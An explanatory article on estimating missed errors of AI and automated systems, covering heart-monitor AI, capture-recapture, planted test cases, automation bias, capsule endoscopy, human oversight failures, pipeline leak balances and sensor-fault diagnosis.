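Medicalgorithmics supplied the study's technology, prepared the data and provided statistical analyses. Its current and former employees helped design the study and wrote the program that selected the strips. The company pays consulting fees to the lead researcher, Linda Johnson, though she designed the study before receiving them. The steering committee included no employees, and the panels did not know who had reported each event, so they could not easily favour the AI. An independent team should still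 repeat the comparison, preferably with technicians who use different software, which Johnson and colleagues concede could change the technicians' results.

A more basic limitation is that an event both readers missed had almost no chance of reaching a panel. The panels also saw some strips of normal rhythm and noise, but these covered a tiny part of the recordings. The AI's sensitivity of 98.6% is therefore measured only against events that at least one reader found. Johnson and colleagues point out that any events both readers missed would lower the true sensitivity of both, though the AI's would still be higher.

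### Estimating what both readers missed

*Capture-recapture* estimates the number of events that neither reader found. It comes from wildlife research, where biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count the marked animals in a second catch. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) applies it to two inspectors who examine the same products and both overlook defects.

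Suppose that reader A finds 900 real events, reader B finds 800, and 760 are the same events. A has found 760 of B's 800, or 95%. If A is equally good at finding all the other events, then A's 900 are 95% of the total:

total ≈ found by A × found by B ÷ found by both = 900 × 800 ÷ 760 ≈ 947.

Together the readers found 900 + 800 − 760 = 940 different events, so about seven escaped them both.

The published rates allow a rough calculation for DeepRhythmAI. Per 1,000 patients, both readers found about 180 critical diagnoses, the AI missed 3.2 that the technicians found, and the technicians missed 44.3 that the AI found. The estimate for diagnoses missed by both is

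3.2 × 44.3 ÷ 180 ≈ 0.8 per 1,000 patients.

This would raise the AI's misses from 3.2 to about 4 per 1,000, which is still very few.

The calculation assumes that the readers miss events independently, an assumption that Butler and Finelli rejected for separately written programs. Suppose there are 1,000 events and noise hides 53 of them from both readers. The readers' results on the other 947 could be the same as those above, and the formula would again give 947. A's sensitivity would seem to be 95% when it is 90%, and the estimate would leave out more than half of A's 100 misses. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this kind of dependence is common in public health and makes the estimated total too low.

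Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, warn that the data cannot be used to test any assumption about events nobody saw. Two statistical models can fit the observed events equally well and give completely different totals. If no assumption is suitable, they recommend giving no estimate.

A checker can at least calculate how much dependence between the AI's misses and the technicians' would change a decision. If the odds of a technician missing a diagnosis were ten times as high when the AI had missed it too, the estimate of diagnoses missed by both would rise from 0.8 to about 8 per 1,000 patients. The AI would miss about 11 per 1,000 instead of 4, and the technicians about 52. The AI would still be the better reader, but a hospital relying on the figure of 3.2 would underestimate the AI's misses by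 more than a factor of three.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture against a known total. A computer replayed the recorded actions of AI agents while a separate ledger counted every action. Two logs also recorded the actions, but Theodoro interrupted both at once for 15 to 45 seconds in each run. With only these two logs, the 95% range for the total included the true number in 10 of 277 runs. The estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions, out of 316 to 353 in each run.

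Theodoro then compared the logs with a different kind of evidence, the changes the actions had left in the system. This time the range included the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Technical problems had ruled out another 23 runs, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. The test used only one set-up, but it shows how much the choice of second reader matters, and a second reader is most useful if it fails for different reasons from the first.

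Even using different evidence does not guarantee a correct estimate. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the other evidence could not show. The range then included the true number only 19% of the time, but it was hardly any wider than before, so anyone looking only at the result would have had no warning.

Mistakes in matching events also distort the estimate. If someone failed to match 40 of the 760 events that both readers found, the apparent overlap would fall to 720 and the estimated total would rise to 1,000. In the example with 53 hidden events, that total would be correct, but only by luck. False alarms also have to be removed before the calculation, because each reader's false alarms would otherwise count as events that the other had missed.

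Choosing the second reader's cases at random solves the problem of dependence. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues did this for 1,029 breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025). Hospitals had reported 64 confirmed recurrences of the cancer. Reviewers also read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, of which the hospitals had reported only 12.

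The other 19 were among 188 patients in the sample with no confirmed hospital report. In the whole group, 965 patients had no such report, so the estimated total is

64 + 965 × 19/188 ≈ 161.5,

with a range from 130 to 204. The hospitals had therefore reported only about 40% of recurrences. It does not matter which patients the hospitals tended to overlook, because chance alone decided whose records the reviewers read. The reviewers do have to recognise every recurrence in those records, however, and recurrences have to be fairly common. About one patient in six had one here. If only one recording in 1,000 contains an event, 200 random recordings will contain 0.2 events on average, and the checker is back where this section began.

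### Planting known events

Testers can avoid searching a million recordings for rare events by creating *planted cases*, which are known events they add to the data. For example, they might splice a confirmed episode of a dangerous heart rhythm into each of 300 normal recordings. If the system finds 270 of the episodes, its sensitivity to planted events is 90%, give or take about three percentage points.

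In 2010, physicists used a planted signal to test an entire search, including the people involved. LIGO in the United States and Virgo in Italy look for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. Nobody had yet detected these waves directly. According to LIGO's account of the test, a few members could secretly add signals to the data, or add none, and the details went into a sealed envelope. On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared, and the scientists on duty noticed it within about a minute.

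The analysts spent months on the signal. They calculated that random noise would produce such a coincidence only once in 7,000 years, requested telescope searches for an afterglow, and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. All who voted agreed that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

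Some details did not match. The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged, apparently in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but according to the envelope, the event involved a black hole and a neutron star in another part of the sky. The team that planted the signal had caused the mismatch by using old software with an outdated signal model and a wrong sign for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these mistakes, they recovered the right values. Testers need to check a planted case as they would any other reference label.

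Finding one planted signal is weak evidence that a search is sensitive, since a search that finds only 5% of such signals would still sometimes find it. This signal was also strong, so it did not test how well the search finds faint ones. The exercise was more useful as a rehearsal of the other steps, from alerting the telescopes to agreeing on what would count as proof.

Planting test signals can also make people doubt real ones. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, members of the LIGO collaboration remembered the earlier test. A speaker in a LIGO presentation (2017) recalls the assurance that nobody had set up a team to plant signals this time. Physicists can wait for such an assurance, but a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm may not be able to.

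Airports deal with this by telling screeners, as soon as they report a suspicious item, whether it was planted. Their X-ray systems project images of bombs, guns and knives into the pictures of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. If the reported item was one of these images, the screener examines the bag again without it.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examines whether screeners at a European airport who found planted images also found real items. Over four years, 728 screeners saw almost 1.2 million planted images. The study also used nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the airport's security. Screeners who found more of the planted images did better in these tests. This is reassuring, because a much smaller earlier study by other researchers had found a modest link in one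 set of data and none in another. The result shows that planted images can identify the better screeners, but not that screeners find the same share of real bombs as of planted ones.

Planted items can be too easy to spot. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one planted image in six looked artificial. In one, a laptop, a watch and a belt lay flat in a tray while the bomb sat at a different angle. The researchers estimated that without such badly aligned items, screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted images instead of 11.7%. Images in which the item seemed to pass through another object had no clear effect. Artificial-looking images therefore made screeners at this airport seem only slightly better than they were.

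An AI system might benefit more than a human reviewer from flaws in how test cases are planted. If testers splice an abnormal rhythm into a recording, the join may leave a small jump in the trace that no cardiologist would notice but a neural network could respond to. Mohl and colleagues used artificial violations to develop their AI checkers, because real ones were scarce, but sensibly left them out of the final measurements.

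Testers also tend to plant the kinds of events they already know about. Suppose that 80% of real events resemble the planted ones, and the system finds 95% of those but only 30% of the rest. The test would then give a sensitivity of 95%, when the true figure is 82%. The simulated particle decays at CMS have the same limitation.

### Following up what happened next

Some misses have consequences that people notice later. If a vibration monitor overlooks a damaged bearing, the machine will probably break down, and an engineer can go back to the readings from the weeks before. If a satellite system fails to mark a patch of forest as cleared, the trees will usually still be missing in next year's images. But if a trigger deletes the record of a particle crossing, there is nothing left to follow up.

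A missed heart rhythm is somewhere in between, because it may do no harm for years and the same harm can have other causes. Suppose the rhythm in the opening example raises the risk of a stroke within a year from 1% to 3%. Of the 100 people whose rhythm the system missed, three will have a stroke, as will about 9,984 of the other 998,400 people it did not flag. Rereading the recordings of all these stroke patients would find about one miss in every 3,300, compared with one in 10,000 in a random check. That is three times as efficient, but it still takes a lot of reading, and the results come a year late.

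The events that a system did report are also hard to judge by their outcomes. If a patient takes medication after a correct report and never has a stroke, the report may look like a false alarm, even though the medication may have prevented the stroke.

Some ECG events that a Philips heart-monitoring service received between July 2022 and July 2024 did not get the review they needed because an analysis step in the software was disabled, according to the FDA's recall database. The agency classed the cause as a use error. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* reports that the events included atrial fibrillation, pauses and ventricular tachycardia, and that the FDA had received reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem. Philips calls it a software configuration issue and says it identified the problem itself.

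The number of missed events can't be inferred from the number of injuries, which leaves out people who came to no harm and people whose doctors never connected the harm with the monitor. Regularly comparing the number of events that arrived with the number that went to review would have been a simpler check, and it might have exposed the problem much earlier, even if no patient had been harmed.

In December 2024 Philips wrote to its customers, and the FDA advised them to look up which patients' data might need reprocessing. Reprocessing can reveal missed events without waiting for a patient to have a stroke, but it requires the original recordings. A company that keeps them can run each new version of its software on old data and have cardiologists check any events that the previous version did not report. Each event they confirm is one the previous version missed. This method cannot find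 events that both versions miss.

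## How well do people catch errors when they do look?

Random samples and reruns of old recordings only put cases in front of a person, who may still overlook the error. For any one error,

chance of catching it = chance that someone checks the output × chance that the checker recognises the error.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors, and people check a random 5% of its outputs and recognise 80% of the errors they see. They would see about 50 errors and catch about 40. Perfect reviewers would catch only about ten more, whereas checking 10% of the outputs would double the number caught to about 80. If people already check every output, they can catch more errors only by reviewing better.

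A clean sample proves less when reviewers miss some errors. The rule of three assumes that they recognise every error. If they recognise only 80%, then 300 clean checks put the upper limit on the error rate at 3 ÷ (300 × 0.8) = 1.25% instead of 1%. The share a person recognises depends on how long they have been looking, how often errors turn up and what the AI has already suggested.

### Long watches, rare targets and false alarms

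In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and respond whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed more double jumps after the first half-hour. Radar operators had a similar task, and so do doctors who read capsule endoscopies. The patient swallows a camera the size of a large pill, which takes about 50,000 images over eight hours, and a doctor spends 30 minutes to two hours reviewing them. *Evaluating the Performance of the TOP100 Tool* (Devanand, Caranfil and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which readers' detection of lesions fell by up to 20% after a single recording.

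People who rarely have to act may stop watching altogether. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators criticised both the driver and Uber, whose system did too little to detect such distraction. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, mentions the crash.

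People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even in short tasks. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed a much larger share of targets when few images contained one. A likely reason is that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner and need more evidence before they report a target.

Recent results with faces are less clear. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with an AI's prediction beside each pair. The photographs showed different men in 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs, depending on the condition. Rarer mismatches had no significant effect on the share of correct answers, but they made people more inclined to answer "same". The test could easily have missed an effect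 on accuracy, since the 5% condition had only two mismatched pairs out of 40. Kokje and colleagues also review earlier experiments without AI. Two of these found no loss of accuracy when mismatches were rare, and one found that people missed more of them.

False alarms cause a different problem, called *alarm fatigue*. Hospital staff or control-room operators who have learned that most alarms mean nothing tend to respond late or not at all. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about language models that rely on other software, summarises research on human operators, where the term for this is *disuse*. The habit is partly reasonable. In the earlier example with a prevalence of 0.4%, only 7% of reports were right, so a nurse who ignored them all would be correct 93% of the time but would also ignore every real event.

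### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem the machine did not flag. Experimenters can easily create errors of commission by showing people a wrong answer, but errors of omission matter more for sensor data because a missed event produces no output to question.

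In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues had 94 people judge 192 pairs of faces. An AI that was right about 93% of the time gave its prediction for three-quarters of the pairs. People did better with the predictions than without them, but when a prediction was wrong, they did worse than people with no help. Part of that drop may be because the pairs the AI got wrong were also harder for people. On average, people with the AI's help were no more accurate than the AI alone.

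The researchers also varied what they told participants about the AI's accuracy, saying it was 95%, saying it was 70%, or giving no figure. The AI was the same in all three conditions, and the differences between them were too small to rule out chance. In a third experiment, participants also saw the AI's rating of how similar the two faces were. This made them more certain of their answers and slightly more accurate overall, but no better at rejecting wrong predictions.

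Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's errors. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among readers at every level of experience. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations led to worse choices when they came with short, easily understood explanations.

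Automation bias may be weaker at work than in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited crowdworkers, who had little reason to care whether, for example, a stranger would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. But experts in an experiment know they are being studied, and they have less reason to be careful on a night shift with hundreds of recordings.

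The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

### What capsule readers gain and what they cannot see

In capsule endoscopy, an AI can choose which images a doctor looks at. Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues (2024) tested this on 133 patients at 14 European centres in *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding*. A reader at each patient's hospital went through the whole video. A reader elsewhere, who did not know the result, saw only the images the AI had selected and marked with blue boxes.

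The AI cut the average video from 28,810 images to 1,199, and the time to read the small bowel from 33.7 minutes to 3.8. Readers with the AI found a possible source of bleeding in 98 patients (73.7%), while readers without it found one in 83 (62.4%). For the lesions most likely to bleed, the difference was smaller (58 patients against 55) and could be due to chance. The AI's makers supplied the equipment, and one of them had given fees or travel support to several of the researchers.

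Counting individual lesions shows where the remaining misses occurred. Of 364 lesions, the AI's selection included 362, and readers recognised 320 of those:

362/364 × 320/362 = 320/364 ≈ 88%.

Readers overlooked 42 of the lesions the AI showed them, more than one in nine, even though a box marked each one. The AI failed to show them two others.

Even so, the true number of hidden lesions may be higher. As in the comparison of AI and technicians on heart recordings, the total leaves out anything that both readings missed. The fairest test of the AI's selection is the 236 lesions that readers found without its help. The AI left out two of them, or less than 1%, but it could have left out a larger share of the lesions that people also struggle to see.

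The loss is much greater when the selection is smaller. Devanand and colleagues compared ordinary readings of 1,374 examinations in Sheffield with readings of only the 100 images that an AI tool had picked from each. The share of examinations that led to a diagnosis fell from 36.0% to 27.5%. Readers of the 100 images reported active bleeding in 64.0% of the examinations where the full reading had found it. For tumours, the figure was only 20.2%. Readers may have overlooked some of these findings in the images they saw. But if a tumour is in none of the 100 images, the reader cannot find it and would see nothing in them that gives a reason to open the full video.

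Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, left the whole video visible and had an AI draw boxes around possible lesions. In 249 examinations from six Japanese hospitals, readers found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions with the boxes and 86.4% without them. Reading time fell modestly, from 17.9 minutes to 13.7. The AI drew an average of about 1,470 boxes per examination, and 63.4% of them did not mark a confirmed lesion. Readers still accepted very few false boxes, perhaps because dismissing a box takes only a glance, whereas a nurse has to walk to a patient's bed to check an alarm.

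Although these readers could look anywhere, they reported no lesion that the AI had not flagged. In their letter about the study, *Open-Source Artificial Intelligence in Small-Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, Toth and Koulaouzidis (2026) warn that readers may come to depend on the boxes. The result does not prove this, because there was little left to find. Readers with the boxes missed only 18 of the known lesions, and the AI may have flagged some of those. Toth and Koulaouzidis want future studies to report whether readers still find lesions in the parts of a video without boxes. Researchers could test this by removing the boxes from some confirmed lesions.

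Studies disagree about false alarms. In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, a trial with 242 patients, readers using AI correctly cleared 96.5% of patients without disease, up from 85.3% without it. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* reports a fall from 99.8% to 53.7% in combined studies. The systems, patients and definitions differ, so a hospital cannot assume either result will apply to its own readers. It is also unclear how much the extra findings benefit patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, a review of research up to 2025.

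### Correcting an error rate for the reviewer's mistakes

Reviewers who miss errors make a system look better than it is, and reviewers who reject correct outputs make it look worse. Let p be the true share of outputs that are wrong, s the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer recognises, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The measured error rate m is then

m = s × p + f × (1 − p), which gives p = (m − f) ÷ (s − f).

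The same formula corrects the share of patients with a disease. In the trial by Spada and colleagues, unaided readers found possible sources of bleeding in 62.4% of patients. They recognised 79.0% of the patients who had one and raised no false alarms, so the corrected share is

(0.624 − 0) ÷ (0.790 − 0) ≈ 0.79, or 105 of the 133 patients.

The correction had to give 105 here, because the 79.0% came from the same 105 patients. It is more useful at other hospitals. If equally good unaided readers elsewhere found a source in 50% of similar patients, the true share would be about 63% (50% divided by 0.79).

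The next table is for an invented reviewer who recognises 80% of wrong outputs and rejects 1% of correct ones.

| True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 2% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |

When errors are rare, most of the outputs that the reviewer rejects are correct. The formula can correct for this only if f is known very precisely. In the last row, assuming that the reviewer rejects 1.1% of correct outputs instead of 1% would give an error rate below zero. It is safer to have a second expert examine every rejected output, which would mean only about 11 outputs in 1,000 checks. The second expert would not find the errors that the first reviewer accepted, so someone still has to measure s, for example with planted cases.

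### Reviewers differ in skill

An average value of s can hide large differences between people. Kokje and colleagues note that even under ideal conditions, people comparing two photographs of faces, including professionals, commonly make errors in 10% to 20% of cases. David Dobolyi and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared their judgements of how similar faces looked with those of six commercial and open-source systems. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that scores varied widely and that the best scorers agreed most with the algorithms. According to the Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, people who are better at recognising faces matched the AI's judgements at least 15% more often.

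Police often let an algorithm propose a face match and have a person confirm it. Dobolyi concludes that organisations need to measure how well that person performs, just as they would test an AI model. This is sound advice, but the study measured people's agreement with the algorithms, not how many of the algorithms' errors they caught, and a reviewer who always agreed would catch none. The ideal reviewer recognises faces well and makes mistakes on different pairs of faces than the algorithm does, so an employer should also test candidates on pairs that the algorithm got wrong.

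AI assistance does not necessarily make up for lack of skill. *From macroscopic screening to microscopic characterization*, a review of bowel imaging, cites a Japanese study of people reading capsule endoscopy images for breaks in the bowel lining. With AI, trainees' detection rate rose from 47% to 55%, still far below the 84% that experts reached without it. Experts' rate rose to 87% with AI.

### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

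The EDPS lists 12 common but mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Two of them, both about the technology, are that a system will only operate in conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over to a person in any other conditions. For example, a heart-monitoring algorithm could encounter an unfamiliar kind of pacemaker and classify the rhythm as normal with high confidence, so no technician would see the recording.

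Organisations tend to assume that automation does not influence a reviewer's judgement, that a decision is not automated if a person signs it off, and that the person has both the authority and the practical means to overrule the system. They also assume that people and machines automatically do better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that reviewers will make up for a poor system. In Poland's employment offices, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups from 2014 to 2019, and advisers were formally allowed to change the result. But they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or banned changes.

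The last three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and want to do it. On whether they are able, the EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that engineers install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the system makes decisions faster than a person can follow, she wrote, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The assumption that reviewers want to do the job failed in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but their targets rewarded the number issued, and many went out without a proper check.

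The EDPS chose its examples to illustrate these assumptions, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often. Still, a technician with a daily quota of heart recordings has much in common with the Polish advisers.

### Which remedies work?

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer reduces but doesn't eliminate over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. Participants answered first and then saw advice from an AI. They abandoned their first answer for incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. In some cases they had no way to work out the right answer, so following the advice was not always careless.

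Judging first also uses up much of the time that AI was supposed to save. In the trial by Spada and colleagues, the unaided readings found seven patients whom the AI-assisted readers had missed, all with lesions very likely to bleed. Those readings took 33.7 minutes for each of the 133 patients, which is about 75 hours in total, or nearly 11 hours for each extra patient found. A second person reading only the images that the AI had selected might have found the same seven in less time, since the selection included the lesion in every case and reading it for all the patients would have taken about eight and a half hours. But that person might have overlooked the same lesions, and could not have found anything that the AI had left out. A hospital could therefore have two people read every selection, and have someone read a random sample of full videos without AI. The full readings would also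 give doctors practice in a skill they might otherwise lose.

Limiting workload addresses both fatigue and haste. The drop of up to 20% after one capsule recording suggests that hospitals should limit how many recordings a doctor reads in a row, but it does not show what the limit should be. A hospital could find out by planting confirmed lesions early and late in a shift and comparing how many its readers miss. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests another simple improvement: making it as quick to correct a label as to accept it.

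Feedback can help or harm, depending on which cases people see. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first completed a round where the AI was always right and received feedback on their own answers. They then relied on the AI more and made more errors when it was wrong. Early experience with a system also strongly shapes how people use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. New reviewers should therefore see some of the system's real mistakes during training. Feedback on planted cases, which airport screeners receive, has the advantage that the right answer is certain.

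Explanations are useful mainly when they make an answer easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task alone. A link to the ten seconds of heart trace behind a label would make the label easier to check, but a fluent paragraph about why the rhythm is probably normal would not.

Selecting better reviewers measurably improves performance. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues tested how well 36 people with exceptional ability to recognise faces could tell real faces from AI-generated ones. These people outperformed a typical sample by 15% and a group of motivated, higher-performing people by 7%. Motivation and general ability therefore seem to explain part of the advantage, so an employer may be able to get some of it without finding people with this rare ability.

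Catching errors helps only if reviewers can act on them. The EDPS recommends enough time for each review, stable working conditions, and protection for people who overrule the system. Authority alone may not be enough, however. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and some from an AI without that safeguard. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A company that wants its technicians to question a heart monitor's output should therefore also look at what it rewards. Technicians paid by the number of recordings they finish lose money each time they disagree with the AI.

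## Can other instruments or other AI systems do the checking?

A person who rereads a heart trace can catch an error by the AI, but not one by the electrode. A second sensor that works on a different principle can expose a faulty electrode. If a chest electrode comes loose and the trace goes flat, an optical pulse sensor on the wrist keeps detecting beats, which shows that the heart has not stopped. A second electrode in the same patch would be a weaker check, because the sweat that loosens one may loosen both.

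Field measurements take longer but often settle whether the AI's reading is correct. A surveyor can visit a field that a satellite map marks as wheat and see what is growing there. Physical laws also provide checks independent of the AI's interpretation. A boiler cannot give off more heat than its fuel supplies, and water that enters a pipe has to flow out, stay in it or leak.

### When the flows in a pipe do not add up

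Suppose that in one hour meter A, at the start of a water pipe, records 500 cubic metres and meter B, at the end, records 480. The water stored in a small tank along the way increases by 5 cubic metres. Then

missing water = inflow − outflow − increase in storage = 500 − 480 − 5 = 15 cubic metres.

Some leak-detection systems leave out the change in storage, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Method gives realistic analysis of leak-detection systems*. Here they would report 20 cubic metres missing instead of 15.

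The imbalance shows that something is wrong between the two meters, but not where, because a leak near A and a leak near B would give the same figure. The *Fact Sheet* from PHMSA, the American pipeline regulator, says that operators usually cannot pinpoint a leak remotely but can nearly always find the affected segment. There may be no leak at all, since meter A could be reading 3% too high.

A third meter, C, further along the pipe helps to separate some of these causes.

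| Cause | Balance from A to B | Balance from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Leak between A and B | 15 missing | Balanced |
| Meter A reads too high | 15 missing | Balanced |
| Meter B reads too low | 15 missing | 15 too many |

A fault in meter B now stands out because it upsets both balances in opposite directions. A fault in meter A still looks like a leak, and an operator can tell them apart only with another measurement at A or a visit to the pipe. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) points out that finding a faulty meter requires redundant data. Redundancy depends on where the meters are as well as how many there are. In an example in *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (2015), a process has three measured flows, but a balance can check only two of them.

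Measurement error also hides small leaks. If each meter has a random error of about 1%, the uncertainty in the hourly balance is about 7 cubic metres, so a leak of 3 cubic metres an hour would go unnoticed. Averaging over a day would reduce the random error to about 1.4 cubic metres an hour, but it would not remove a constant error in one meter. Alaska DEC's *Pipeline Leak Detection* reports that thermal effects on the state's pipelines have caused false alarms and may hide real leaks.

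In *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what pressure and flow can reveal about leaks. They took the locations of 194 leaks that a Chinese water utility had repaired and simulated the readings each leak would have produced. Even at the best-placed point in the network, the typical leak changed the pressure by the equivalent of about 2 millimetres of water. The assumed measurement noise was 150 millimetres, so no algorithm could have located most of these leaks from pressure alone.

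The flow into each district was more useful, because a leak raises it by exactly the amount that escapes. From this, the software picked a district for 85 of the 194 leaks and was right every time. A crew with listening equipment would then have to find the pipe. The perfect score is less impressive because the simulation used the same law of conservation as the software. The researchers also had to assume how accurate the flow meters were, and under other assumptions the software picked a district for between 29% and 56% of the leaks.

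Comparing neighbouring sensors helps distinguish a leak from a broken gauge. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) explains that a leak lowers the pressure at several sensors, with less effect at greater distances, whereas a biased sensor usually deviates alone. In simulated tests by Mu and colleagues, the software did not mistake any of 75 sensor faults for a leak. It recognised only 39 of them as sensor faults, but most of its other errors would not have led to unnecessary digging.

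### Did the world change, or only the reading?

Klymenko's *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) gives three possible causes of an unexpected reading, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Typical signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The process changed | A shift at a speed that is physically possible | Adjust the process |
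| The instrument is failing | Drift, growing noise, a stuck value, an impossibly fast shift | Repair the sensor |
| Something corrupted the data on the way | Isolated spikes, zeros, gaps, exact repeats of earlier readings | Repair the connection and distrust that stretch of data |

Readings from one sensor are not always enough to distinguish a real change from a sensor error. A level sensor's reading is the true level plus the sensor's error plus noise. If the reading rises by 2 centimetres, the water may have risen or the error may have grown, and the numbers would be the same. Klymenko proves that no test on those numbers alone can do better than guessing.

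A physical limit can help distinguish a sensor fault from a real change. In one of Klymenko's simulations, a pump can change the level in a tank by at most 0.075 centimetres a second. A real rise of 4 centimetres therefore takes at least 53 seconds, so a reading that jumps that far in five seconds must come from a fault. When Klymenko removed this rule, the share of sudden sensor shifts that the software attributed to the instrument fell from 99.1% to zero. Small shifts remain ambiguous even with the rule, as the software recognised only 24% of sensor shifts of 1 centimetre in the tank, compared with at least 97% of those of 2.5 centimetres or more.

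Klymenko tested the method by adding 13 types of event to simulated readings and to real recordings from a water-circulation rig. The software combines standard statistical tests with fixed rules that an operator can inspect, and it does not use a trained AI model.

| One sensor only | Simulated readings | Recorded readings |
|---|---|---|
| Events added | 2,942 | 2,040 |
| Detected | 96.3% | 80.8% |
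| Correct cause, among those detected | 91.2% | 84.5% |
| False alarms per hour | 0.22 | 3.6 |

The software detected an event and correctly named its cause in about 88% of cases on simulated readings and 68% on recorded ones. It would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour, or about 86 a day, enough for an operator to learn to ignore it.

The software failed most clearly on slow drift. It detected 207 cases of a drifting sensor but attributed only two to the instrument, usually concluding that the process had changed. The proof predicts this, because a slowly drifting sensor gives the same readings as a tank whose level is slowly rising.

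A second sensor that measures how fast the level is changing largely solves the problem. Adding up its readings gives an independent estimate of the level, and a drifting level sensor's readings move steadily away from that estimate. With this extra sensor, the software correctly identified 198 of 213 detected drifts, and the share of all events for which it identified the correct cause rose from 91.2% to 99.0%. The simulated second sensor never failed, but a real one can also drift and would then need its own check.

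Klymenko also tried the method on 33 experiments in which people had disturbed the water rig by operating its valves and pumps. It detected 32 of the disturbances but raised 46 false alarms an hour. A much simpler method detected all 33 with 11 false alarms an hour, though it typically took 35 seconds to detect a disturbance instead of 15. The recordings are not labelled with causes, so they cannot be used to test whether the software would give operators the right reason.

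### Letting a language model explain the verdict

Output such as "level change 7.4σ" means little to most operators, so Klymenko next asked whether a language model could put it into words. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026), the statistical software decides on the cause and the model writes two or three sentences about it. Ordinary code then applies six rules. The explanation must

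- have the right format;
- name the cause that the software chose;
- contain only numbers that appear in the evidence, allowing for rounding;
- recommend a next step that fits the cause;
- not assert a different cause;
- be no longer than 80 words.

If it breaks any of these rules, the operator sees a standard text instead.

Four small models each explained 260 incidents, and one did so through each of two software frameworks. Of the 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed the rule checks and four failed because of a formatting error. The software that diagnosed the incidents had chosen the wrong cause in 26 of them, and every passing explanation of those incidents repeated the mistake. The rules ensure that the explanation matches the verdict, so an operator can't tell from convincing wording whether the verdict is right.

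The rules also let through some errors of meaning. Klymenko read 50 accepted explanations and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. Some of the others described growing noise as a constant error. Two explanations misused a real number, reporting the 40 seconds the software took to decide as the time a sensor had been stuck. Klymenko built the system and was the only person to rate the explanations, so an independent reader might be stricter.

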